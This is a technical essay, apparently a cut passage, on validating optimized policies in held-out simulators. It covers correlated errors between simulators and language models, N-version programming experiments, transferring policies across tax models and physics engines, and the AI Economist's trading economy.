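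The formula can also be used to weigh a simulator's independence against its accuracy. Suppose A errs in 10% of cases and the tester has two candidates for B. One errs in 30% of cases, independently of A, so both err in 3%. The other errs in 10% of cases but its errors have a correlation of 0.2 with A's, so both err in 2.8%. The correlated candidate misses slightly fewer of A's errors and wrongly contradicts A in 7% of cases, compared with 27% for the independent one.

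### How many independent simulators a group is worth

A tester with several simulators might average their predictions. If n simulators have errors with variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of m independent simulators would have variance σ²/m. Equating the two gives the effective number of simulators:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

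Five simulators with r = 0.36 are equivalent to 5/2.44, or about 2, independent ones. Each added simulator helps less than the last, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.8 here. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula above, that result would require an average correlation of about 0.44.

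The effective number describes only the part of the error that varies from case to case. If all five simulators overestimate revenue by 1 point on average, their average prediction does too. The effective number is also too high for a policy that an optimizer chose.

### How much of a false gain survives

Suppose an optimizer compares 1,000 policies in simulator A, and all of them have the same true value as the baseline. Suppose also that A's errors on them, measured relative to the baseline, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The highest of 1,000 such draws averages about 3.2s, so the winning policy appears to beat the baseline by about that much in A, even though its true gain is zero.

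If B's errors have the same size and the two sets of errors are jointly normal with correlation r, B's error on any policy can be written as

e_B = r·e_A + √(1 − r²)·z

where z has mean zero, standard deviation s and no connection with e_A. The optimizer picked the winner by e_A and had no access to z, so z still averages zero for the winner. B therefore shows an average gain of r × 3.2s. At r = 0.5, half of the false gain survives the held-out test.

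Testers therefore can't safely treat a gain over the baseline in B as proof of a real improvement, though this is a common reading of the test. With r = 0.5, the winner beats the baseline in B about 97% of the time even though it is no better in reality. With r = 0, it would still do so half the time. A tester should instead compare the gain in B with r times the gain in A, which is the average gain in B when the policy is no better in reality. If a tax schedule gains 12 points in A and 6 in B, and r is 0.5, the held-out result is no evidence that any of the gain is real.

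A longer search increases the false gain but not the share of it that also appears in B. With a million policies, the winner's false gain in A averages about 4.9s, and r times that still appears in B. Averaging several held-out simulators leaves the share unchanged if each has the same correlation with A. If B's errors are typically twice as large as A's, the share doubles to 2r.

An r estimated from past reforms may not hold for the policy the optimizer picks. Governments have mostly tried moderate policies, while an optimizer often picks an unusual one that neither team had data on. If both teams filled that gap with the same textbook assumption, their simulators' errors will be more strongly correlated for that policy than for past reforms. Testers who are unsure of r can repeat the calculation with values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and see whether the conclusion changes.

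### Programs that separate teams wrote

In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether programs written separately have unrelated errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Estimates of the system's reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared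 the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed in all the same cases, though independent failures would be expected to coincide less than once.

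Auditing where the programs came from would not have revealed their shared faults. Those that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, and they concluded that none came from flaws in the specification. Four students compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line.

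About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may cause this, because it removes the odd mistakes that only one programmer makes and leaves the subtle ones that many people make. Simulator builders may well do the same, since a team will fix a rule that makes its simulated workers do something absurd but won't fix behaviour that everyone finds plausible.

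Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. The programmers were students and the programs were short, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that later experiments gave similar results. They also point out that diversity still helped in the original experiment, where a majority vote of three programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

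### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that needs no contact between the teams. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. For any one input, two programs written separately fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come up, and averaging over all inputs gives

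P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and colleagues work through a small case with five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and each makes between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. Two programs written by teams with nothing in common except the problem fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. The correlation between their failures is 0.64.

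For simulators, past and future policies take the place of inputs. It is fairly easy to model how people change their working hours after a small tax cut, because many such cuts have happened. It is hard for any team to model how people rearrange their finances after a new wealth tax. Two careful teams will tend to be right about the first and wrong about the second, though their errors need not be in the same direction. The errors are likely to share a direction if the usual mistake is to leave out one of the ways people respond.

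Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose half of all reforms mainly change working hours and half mainly change tax avoidance. Simulators based on economic theory get 10% of the first group wrong and 50% of the second, while simulators fitted to tax records get 50% of the first wrong and 10% of the second. Every simulator is wrong on 30% of reforms overall, so two with independent errors would both be wrong on 9%. Two theory-based simulators are both wrong on 13%, but a theory-based simulator and one fitted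 to tax records are both wrong on only 5%.

Nobody can count on errors being so neatly opposed. Littlewood and colleagues describe one experiment that found a negative correlation, but call the result rather contrived because the researchers had planted the errors. They also warn that a very different method may be so unreliable that a pair of programs, one made with each method, does worse than two made with the better method. Their main practical conclusion is that engineers must measure the dependence between two versions instead of assuming they are independent.

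### Language models as simulated people

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many implementations of one specification. A tester could ask several models to write held-out simulators. More often, language models play the simulated people directly, as customers, voters or survey respondents. A tester might then tune a policy on one company's model and test it on another's, but the two models may share errors.

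*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results for 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33% and 13% agreement, respectively. That baseline is easy to exceed because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

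Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, as one would expect from an audit of their origins. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Choosing the two best models from rival companies may therefore be a poor way to avoid shared errors.

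Forecasting questions allow the full procedure with signed errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated the probabilities, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. The mean of 0.77 barely changed after removing questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

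Those correlations probably overstate how far the models share mistakes. Each error is a probability minus an outcome of 0 or 1, and the same outcome is subtracted for all three models. Two forecasters who always give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. For held-out tests, the average effects of past policies are therefore a better benchmark than the outcomes of single events, because chance affects averages less.

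Gorbett and colleagues studied whether testers benefit from pairing models from different families. They compared 15 openly available models on statements with known truth values, mostly using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that label statements true or false based on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But both models accepted the same false statement almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

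So little changed because, under the joint-error formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and each model's own error rate accounted for the rest. Two of the families had only one model each, which was less accurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left those families out, the improvement was still at most about one percentage point, while individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. A tester would learn more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

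These studies used questions with right answers, whereas a simulated person has to behave like a real one, including in their mistakes and moods. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, compared eleven models with human data on party preference, immigration, religion and a corporate scandal. Without profiles of the people they were meant to represent, all eleven gave the wrong mix of answers, and between 13% and 83% of the simulated answers, depending on the model and topic, would have had to change to match the human data. Simulating more people made the results steadier but did not remove the bias, much as running a simulator with new random seeds does not correct an error in its average.

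*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identified one such bias in simulated customers. The study had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. The models were more cooperative than the people. They gave all their details at once and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which created what Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

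Zhou and colleagues also sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success with real and simulated customers at each level. This can reveal errors that cancel out in an overall average, such as too much success on hard tasks and too little on easy ones. But their summary measure averages the sizes of the gaps without their signs. A tester needs the signs to find out whether two simulators share an error, because two simulators that are each 10 points off may be wrong in opposite directions.

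*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides signed errors for several simulators on the same benchmark. Phan and colleagues kept the agent, built on GPT-5.5, fixed and changed only who played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the customer. The simulators' results differed by at most 2 points, but all three overestimated the agent's success rate by about 20 points. A tester who tuned an agent on one and checked it on the other two would have seen excellent agreement despite this shared error. Phan and colleagues attribute the bias to companies training assistants to be helpful and explicit, which makes them unlike a vague or impatient customer.

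With two smaller Qwen models, which had no special training as simulated users, the agent's success rate was instead 16.0 and 14.9 points too low. Simulators trained specifically to imitate users were off by at most 10.3 points. For this agent, checking a leading model against a Qwen model would have revealed more than checking it against another leading model, because the Qwen models' errors had the opposite sign from the leading models' errors.

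The 20-point error is in the level of success, and part of it may cancel when a tester compares a tuned agent with a baseline in the same simulator. The measured gain is still right if overly cooperative simulated customers help both agents equally, but it is wrong if tuning taught the agent to rely on that cooperation, for example by never asking for details that simulated customers always volunteer. To check this, the tester can have real people talk to both agents on a sample of tasks, compute the error in each simulator's measured gain on each task, and correlate the simulators' errors across tasks.

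## Moving a policy into a simulator with a different code base

Even a well-chosen held-out simulator gives a misleading score if the tester connects the policy to it incorrectly. Before attributing a poor score to the policy, the tester has to transfer the policy without changing what it does, check the connection with policies whose results are predictable, and give the simulated people time to respond.

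### Connecting the policy

The tester first lists everything the policy reads and everything it sets, then writes an adapter, a short program that translates the new simulator's observations for the policy and the policy's actions for the simulator. Robot engineers do this routinely. Two physics engines may list a robot's joints in different orders, so a command meant for the knee could reach the ankle. To prevent this, NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer* has users reorder observations and actions with a file that gives the joint names in both orders.

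Reordering can't fix every mismatch. If the invented tax simulator Alder reports income per worker and Birch reports it per household, the tester has to calculate income per worker from Birch's individual records. If the policy uses people's savings as an input and Birch doesn't track savings, filling the gap with zeros would amount to assuming that nobody has any. It is better to retune the policy in Alder without that input before running anything in Birch.

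Some actions need less translation between simulators than others. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) describes a policy that picks up mugs by steering the robot's gripper rather than its individual joints, so it needed no joint remapping in a second engine. But that engine used simplified shapes for the finger pads and the mug handle. It also used a standardized lift, so the test covered reaching and touching the mug but not the policy's own lifting.

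Units and time steps can also differ between simulators. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) connects several physics engines to one learning program. It converts angles to radians, rescales actions to each engine's joint limits, and clips any that exceed them. In economic simulators, time steps cause subtler errors. A rule that sets taxes once a year should act on every twelfth step of a monthly simulator, keep its rates constant in between, and take twelve-month totals as input. Growth of 1% a month is 12.7% a year, and a yearly discount factor of 0.95 becomes about 0.9957 a month.

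The welfare measure must also match. The safest method is to ignore the new simulator's built-in score and apply the training simulator's formula to the new simulator's raw records. Small differences in definition can change scores by more than the effect the tester is looking for. *∇Mimic* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that imitate recorded movements, scored the same policies with two versions of one speed measurement. Switching versions changed scores by 0.003 to 0.007 on a scale with a maximum of 1, while moving a finished policy between two engines changed them by at most 0.001.

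Finally, the tester calibrates both simulators to the same facts about the country before the reform, such as wages, hours, employment and the existing tax code. The calibration should not include how people respond to a new tax, because the test is supposed to compare the two simulators' predictions of that response.

A setting that works in one simulator can fail in another. *SKooP* (2026), a study of legged robots, reports that the Isaac Gym simulator sets the rotational inertia of the motors to zero by default, and that this value causes failure in MuJoCo. The study used a small positive value in its MuJoCo tests.

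Copying settings can also hide the error that the test should find. *∇Mimic* reports that policies trained in an engine where the robot's limbs could pass through each other scored 0.87 there. Switching on collisions between limbs cut the score to 0.75. A tester who switched those collisions off in the second engine to match the first would have seen good agreement and missed the fault. Both simulators should match the known facts about the real world, even if that leaves a difference between them.

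### Running the baseline first

Before trying the optimized policy, the tester runs the baseline in both simulators and compares the welfare score and its parts, such as average hours, tax revenue, and income by group. Comparing only the total score could miss errors that cancel each other out.

The baseline may not test every part of the adapter. If the adapter reverses the order of the tax brackets, a flat-tax baseline will still give the same result, because every bracket has the same rate. A few simple checks can catch such faults. A tax of zero should raise no revenue, and a tax on the top bracket alone should take money only from top earners.

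If the two simulators disagree about the baseline, the tester looks for the cause and repairs any fault in the connection. If a disagreement remains because Birch's theory implies shorter hours at the same wages, the tester can leave the difference in levels uncorrected and compare gains over the baseline. The tester should finish all repairs before first running the optimized policy in Birch. Otherwise the tester will be tempted to keep adjusting the adapter until the policy does well.

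### Letting the simulated people re-adapt

Re-adaptation means letting the simulated people adjust to the new policy before measuring its score. It matters most in simulators whose people learn by trial and error, because they start with habits that they learned under the old policy. Freezing those habits brings back the problem that Lucas described, and it can reverse the result. Suppose the tester tries two policies in a held-out simulator where workers can change jobs:

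| Policy | Score with frozen habits | Score after re-adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing taxes | 100 | 100 |
| Surtax on welders | 110 | 98 |
| Subsidy for night shifts | 97 | 104 |

When people's habits are frozen, the surtax gains 10 points, close to the 12 it gained in the training simulator. The simulator allows job changes, but nobody has had the chance to make one. The subsidy looks harmful because it goes only to people who already work nights, and the money comes out of payments to poorer workers. Once people can respond, welders leave their trade, more workers take night shifts, and the ranking reverses.

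To run re-adaptation fairly, the tester lets the population settle under the baseline and then makes two copies of it. One copy stays under the baseline, and the other gets the new policy, which stays fixed throughout. Both copies receive the same number of further learning steps. Without the baseline copy, the tester could credit the new policy with improvements that people would have learned anyway.

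The tester should state the number of learning steps in advance and make it several times what the population needed to settle under the baseline. To check that the population has settled, the tester can compare average scores from the third and fourth quarters of the run, start a second population with different habits to see whether it ends up in the same place, and retrain one group alone to see whether it can still do better for itself. If behaviour keeps cycling, an average over several cycles is more informative than the final score.

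Such checks can still miss slow changes. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a model in which 20 agents can cheat, punish cheats, and punish anyone who fails to punish a cheat. He ran it five times for 100 generations, and each time a norm against cheating took hold. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005), Galan and Izquierdo reprogrammed the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm had almost always taken hold after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

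While nobody cheats, an agent's readiness to punish has no effect on its payoff, so that readiness drifts at random. It can eventually drift so low that agents gain by cheating, and the norm collapses. A tester who stopped as soon as the score was steady would have missed the collapse.

Galan and Izquierdo also point out that time steps in many social models have no definite length. When a simulator's steps do correspond to real time, early scores are worth reporting alongside the settled score. For example, a tax that works for ten years before people learn to avoid it might still suit a government that rewrites its tax code every five years.

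### Aligning two models of culture

Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, tested whether one agent-based model could reproduce the results of another that had been built separately. They tried to reproduce Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. In that model, agents, which could represent villages, sit on a square grid, and each has several cultural attributes, such as dress or language. An agent is more likely to copy a neighbour the more the two already have in common. Copying stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, and the main result is the number of distinct cultural regions left.

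In the other model, Sugarscape, agents move, eat, trade, fight and reproduce. To align it with Axelrod's model, its builders stopped the agents from moving and let them see only their four nearest neighbours. They also put an agent on every cell, changed the wraparound landscape to a bounded square, matched the number of attributes and possible values, and replaced Sugarscape's rule for cultural change with Axelrod's.

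The team left one difference between the models in place because it looked small. Sugarscape activated every agent once, in random order, before any agent had another turn. Axelrod's model drew a new agent at random each time, so some agents could act twice before others acted once. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the results were statistically indistinguishable. The exception was a 20-by-20 grid, where Axelrod's model ended with an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape with 9.23. When the team switched Sugarscape to Axelrod's activation order, the gap in the number of regions disappeared.

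Another discrepancy emerged two months later, as the team prepared to write up the results. In Axelrod's model the active agent changed its own culture, whereas in Sugarscape it changed a neighbour's. Agents at the edge of the grid have fewer neighbours, so they had fewer chances to change in Sugarscape. Axtell corrected this before producing the published figures.

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three levels of equivalence:

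- **Numerical identity** means that the models produce exactly the same numbers, which nobody should expect when both involve chance.
- **Distributional equivalence** means that statistical tests cannot tell the models' distributions of results apart.
- **Relational equivalence** means that the models show the same relationships, for example that the number of regions falls as the grid grows beyond a certain size.

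For the baseline check, a tester can often expect at most relational equivalence between two simulators with different theories. Distributional equivalence is a sensible aim when the second simulator implements the same theory in new code.

Axtell and colleagues also noted a problem with their own statistical approach. They treated the models as equivalent unless a test found a significant difference, which makes equivalence easier to establish with fewer runs. A tester can avoid this by setting a tolerance in advance and requiring the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall inside it. Suppose the tolerance is 2 welfare points, the measured difference is 0.3, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5. With 10 runs of each simulator, the 95% interval extends from about −4.4 to 5.0, so the difference is not significant but the test has not shown agreement either.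 With 100 runs of each, the interval extends from about −1.1 to 1.7, which is within the tolerance.

Axelrod's model is simple enough to describe in a few paragraphs, but aligning Sugarscape with it took about 60 hours. The Sugarscape team had to meet Axelrod to resolve ambiguities in his written account.

A held-out test should use this procedure only temporarily. Sugarscape reproduced Axelrod's results using his rule for cultural change, so the agreement was no evidence that the rule is true. A tester can first replace Birch's rule for choosing working hours with Alder's. If crude policies then score alike in both simulators, the connection probably works. The tester restores Birch's rule before the real test, and any new difference comes from the theory of behaviour. Axtell and colleagues did something similar when they let Sugarscape's agents move again, on a larger landscape, and the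 average number of cultures fell from 21.3 to 1.1.

### A one-step delay that changed a published result

A later replication shows how much a model's results can depend on when its simulated people learn. In 2002 Macy and Sato published a model to explain why Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do. In the model, people who move between neighbourhoods learn to judge strangers, so moderate mobility raises trust, but too much destroys it.

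Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, rebuilt the model from its published description and could not reproduce the result. They had to guess at some rules. For instance, the original paper said that agents "give the appropriate signal" of their intentions, without making clear whether a cheat could pose as honest.

In *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, Will (2009) then built a version that followed the original code, used the same parameters and random seeds, and came close to the published results. In that code, newcomers to a neighbourhood didn't update their readiness to trade with strangers until they had stayed for a full round. When Will removed this delay, mobility no longer affected trust in strangers.

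Macy and Sato agreed that the delay was unnecessary but replied that Will had left the learning rate at its maximum of 1.0. With the rate at 0.5, trust in the revised model nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2, then fell at higher mobility. In their original results, the reversal came only at a mobility of 0.9, far above the rates seen in rich countries.

The reply shows that the general idea still holds, but also that the effect depends on how fast people learn. The exchange does not establish that 0.5 is a realistic learning rate. If a policy succeeds in a held-out simulator at one rate, the tester should therefore try others before relying on the result.

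### Controllers in other physics engines

Robotics has produced many more tests across code bases than economics has. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) ran an early systematic test in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* They trained controllers for five standard tasks, repeated each combination of task, engine and learning method with 100 random seeds, and ran the finished controllers in every available version of the task. Controllers trained in MuJoCo transferred best, and none trained in the engine PyBullet generalized. The average scores are below, with learning methods in brackets.

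| Task | Trained in PyBullet, scored there | Same controllers in MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo, scored there | Same controllers in PyBullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (TD3) | 182 | 2 | 199 | 112 |
| Balancing a jointed pole (PPO) | 1,855 | 95 | 1,709 | 1,141 |
| Walking on four legs (SAC) | 956 | −155 | 138 | 448 |

These numbers don't isolate the effect of the physics. In the walking task, most of the variables that the PyBullet version gave the controller were dummies, so a controller trained there received unfamiliar inputs in MuJoCo. A high score after a move also needs a reference point. In the last row, the MuJoCo-trained walkers scored more than three times as high in PyBullet as in MuJoCo, but less than half as high as walkers trained in PyBullet. PyBullet's version of the task may have been easier to score well on.

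Random seeds accounted for much of the variation. MuJoCo-trained controllers for the first task scored from about 75 to 200 in PyBullet, depending on the seed. A tester who moved only one controller could have reported either a heavy loss or a perfect transfer.

Newer experiments match the engines more carefully, but their results still range from no loss to near-total failure. In *∇Mimic*, policies kept their average score of 0.930 on a second engine with the same robot model and settings. But both engines compute the same MuJoCo equations, so the test could catch only programming errors.

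*UniLab* (2026) moved humanoid policies between two engines in both directions and compared the results with each policy's performance in its own training engine. Success stayed at 100% for walking, dancing and a flip off a wall. In a shuttle run it fell from 100% to 92% in one direction and from 97% to 91% in the other. The success rate can stay the same while accuracy drops. In the wall flip, the average position error grew by 33% in one direction and 44% in the other, even though no episode ended early. Each result comes from a single trained policy, so it doesn't measure the variation between seeds that was so large in 2020.

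Lei and colleagues found far larger losses despite aligning their engines. Policies trained in IsaacSim to imitate human movements succeeded 95.7% of the time there and 3.6% of the time in MuJoCo. Policies trained in Isaac Gym fell from 100% to 50%. (Training in three engines at once raised success in MuJoCo to about 56%, but it also uses up engines that could have served as held-out tests.)

A loss that appears after a move may also be unrelated to the new engine. In *PhySA* (2026), a study of how to reward simulated humanoids for walking, one training run reduced joint acceleration by 59.5%. Three repeat runs with new seeds in the same engine reduced it by only 7.2% on average, and three runs in another engine reduced it by 2.2% on average. Neither average was statistically significant. Comparing only the first run with the other engine would have suggested that the engine caused the loss,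 although most of the reduction had already disappeared in the repeat runs.

### What carries over to models of people

Several practices from these experiments also suit simulators of people: testing policies from several training runs, changing one setting at a time, and measuring how well a policy tuned in the second simulator can perform there.

The success rates from robotics don't carry over to economics. Physics engines approximate the same laws of motion, so two engines that simulate the same robot should nearly agree, and a large gap usually comes from a setting or a numerical method. Economists have no comparable laws for how people choose how many hours to work. If a gap between two economic simulators remains after careful alignment, it may therefore come from the difference in theory for which the tester chose the second simulator.

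Physical systems also don't need re-adaptation. Taxpayers change their habits when the tax changes, but a robot's leg weighs the same whichever controller moves it. Engineers can often settle a disagreement between engines with a short trial on hardware, while a government can't test a tax schedule that quickly. *∇Mimic* reports running two earlier versions of its policy on a real robot, seven trials each, without a fall.

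### Signs that the move caused the failure

When an optimized policy does badly in the held-out simulator, these signs point to a faulty connection and not to exploitation:

- The baseline, or a policy known to work, collapses too.
- The policy's observations are outside the range it met in training from the very first step, before any simulated person has responded.
- Its actions stay pinned at a limit that they rarely reached in the training simulator.
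- The score recovers after a repair that has nothing to do with behaviour, such as converting monthly income to yearly income.
- The policy also fails in its own training simulator when the tester converts that simulator's data to the new format and passes them through the adapter.

Both exploitation and a faulty connection can produce unusual observations and actions, and timing helps to tell them apart. In the welding example, the number of welders would start at a normal level in the held-out simulator and fall far below its range in training as workers left the trade. The policy might then raise the surtax to its limit to replace the lost revenue. With a faulty connection, the strange values would usually be there before anyone had changed jobs.

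## Running the test and reading the results table

The tester can run the optimized policy in the held-out simulator once the adapter works and the simulated people can respond. Most of the choices that make the result trustworthy come before that run, because a tester who has already seen the scores can usually find a comparison that makes the policy look good.

### Settling the test in advance

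The protocol has six steps:

1. Freeze the policy. The tester saves the finished policy and its adapter and changes neither from then on. If the policy is a rule that resets tax rates every year, the rule stays fixed but the rates can still move.
2. Write down the pass mark, the baseline, the welfare measure and the number of runs.
3. Run the baseline in the held-out simulator, along with other established policies, such as no taxes or a formula from tax theory.
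4. Train a new policy inside the held-out simulator, with the same method and computing budget as the original. This is the native policy.
5. Run the frozen policy on the same random seeds as the others.
6. Report every score with an interval, including the scores of runs that went badly.

Step 4 trains the native policy in the held-out simulator to show how much an optimizer can gain there. This doesn't break the rule against training in a held-out simulator, as long as nobody uses the native policy to alter the frozen one. If even the native policy barely beats the baseline, a small gain for the frozen policy isn't much of a failure.

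Suppose a wage subsidy tuned in Alder gains 8 points there over the existing rules, and past reforms suggest that the errors of Alder and Birch have a correlation of 0.5. If the subsidy achieved nothing in reality, Birch would still show an average gain of about 4 points, so 4 is a sensible pass mark. The subsidy passes if the whole 95% interval for its gain in Birch lies above 4 and fails if the whole interval lies below 4. If the interval includes 4, the test is inconclusive. The tester should decide beforehand how many extra runs an inconclusive result allows, because adding runs until the interval lies above 4 makes a false pass more likely.

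### Paired seeds and repeated training

Scores vary from run to run, and pairing random seeds can remove much of that variation from a comparison. The tester runs the baseline and the optimized policy on the same n seeds, takes the difference for each seed, and averages the differences. The variance of this average is

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two policies' scores and ρ is the correlation between their scores across seeds. With separate seeds, the last term disappears. If both standard deviations are 10 and ρ is 0.82, pairing cuts the standard deviation of a single difference from 14.1 to 6. For a 95% interval that extends 1.5 points either side, the tester needs 62 pairs of runs with shared seeds and 342 without.

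Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the effect of pairing seeds in TaxAI, a tax simulator with 100 households. Sharma trained tax policies with and without a universal basic income on 22 shared seeds, which fixed the randomness in both training and the simulated economy. The correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome. When the government pursued both output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth, where 0 means perfect equality, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

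Pairing helps only if a seed controls the same events in both runs. Seed 7 might produce a shortage of wood in Alder and an unusual spread of skills in Birch. A tester can therefore pair two policies within Birch, but gains nothing by pairing one policy's runs across the two simulators. Sharma points out that pairing makes a comparison less precise if the paired results are negatively correlated.

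Training is random too, and more episodes can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose a tester trains five policies and runs each for 100 episodes. Scores vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, and the policies' true averages vary with a standard deviation of 8. Treating the 500 episodes as independent gives a standard error of about 1 point for the training method's average score. The correct figure is 3.7, because there are only five policies. A claim about a training method therefore needs many training runs, though a government that wants to adopt one schedule can freeze it and run many episodes.

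### Retained gain and regret

Simulators can start from different levels of welfare, so a policy that scores 500 in one and 400 in another hasn't necessarily lost a fifth of its value. The tester should compare policies only within a column of the cross-evaluation table, which has one row per policy and one column per simulator.

Two measures summarize a policy's position in its column. Write J_B(p) for the score of policy p in simulator B, b for the baseline, and m for the policy with the highest known score in B, which may be the baseline itself. Then

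retained gain = [J_B(p) − J_B(b)] / [J_B(m) − J_B(b)]

regret = J_B(m) − J_B(p)

If the existing rules score 200 in Birch, the frozen wage subsidy scores 207 and the native policy scores 210, the subsidy has a retained gain of 0.7 and a regret of 3 points. A retained gain of 1 means no known policy does better in that simulator, 0 means the policy matches the baseline, and a negative value means it does worse than the baseline.

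Changing a simulator's welfare units or zero point doesn't change retained gain, so the tester can compare it across columns. Regret is in the simulator's own units, which makes it harder to compare but shows whether the shortfall is large enough to matter. Retained gain is unstable when the best policy is only slightly better than the baseline, and undefined when the baseline is the best policy, because the denominator is then zero.

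Both measures depend on how thoroughly people have searched for better policies. A better policy found later will lower the retained gain and raise the regret, even if the policy under test hasn't changed. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good m is, as in the optimizer's curse. Scoring m again on fresh seeds corrects this.

### The AI Economist's trading economy

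In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2023), Zhao, Trott and colleagues ran this kind of test on the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues' tax planner. In the version they used, four workers gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses.

The workers differ in how much they earn from building a house. Zheng and colleagues report that less skilled builders learn to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled buy the materials and build houses. High earners also learn to avoid tax by shifting income between years so that more of it is taxed at low rates. The planner can observe the workers' trades but not their skills.

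A worker who holds C coins and has done an amount of labour L has the utility

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L

The risk aversion parameter η sets how quickly extra coins lose value. For a worker with C coins, one more adds about C^(−η) to utility. At 100 coins, that is 0.60 if η is 0.11, 0.35 if η is 0.23 and 0.29 if η is 0.27. Labour always lowers utility by the same amount, so workers with a higher η have less reason to work.

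The welfare score is the product of equality and productivity. Productivity is the workers' total income. Equality is 1 if all incomes are the same and 0 if one worker earns everything, and the program computes it as 1 − N/(N−1) times the Gini index, where N is the number of workers. Four workers who earn 10 coins each produce a score of 40. If they earn 5, 5, 10 and 20, total income is still 40, but equality drops to 0.58 and the score drops to 23.

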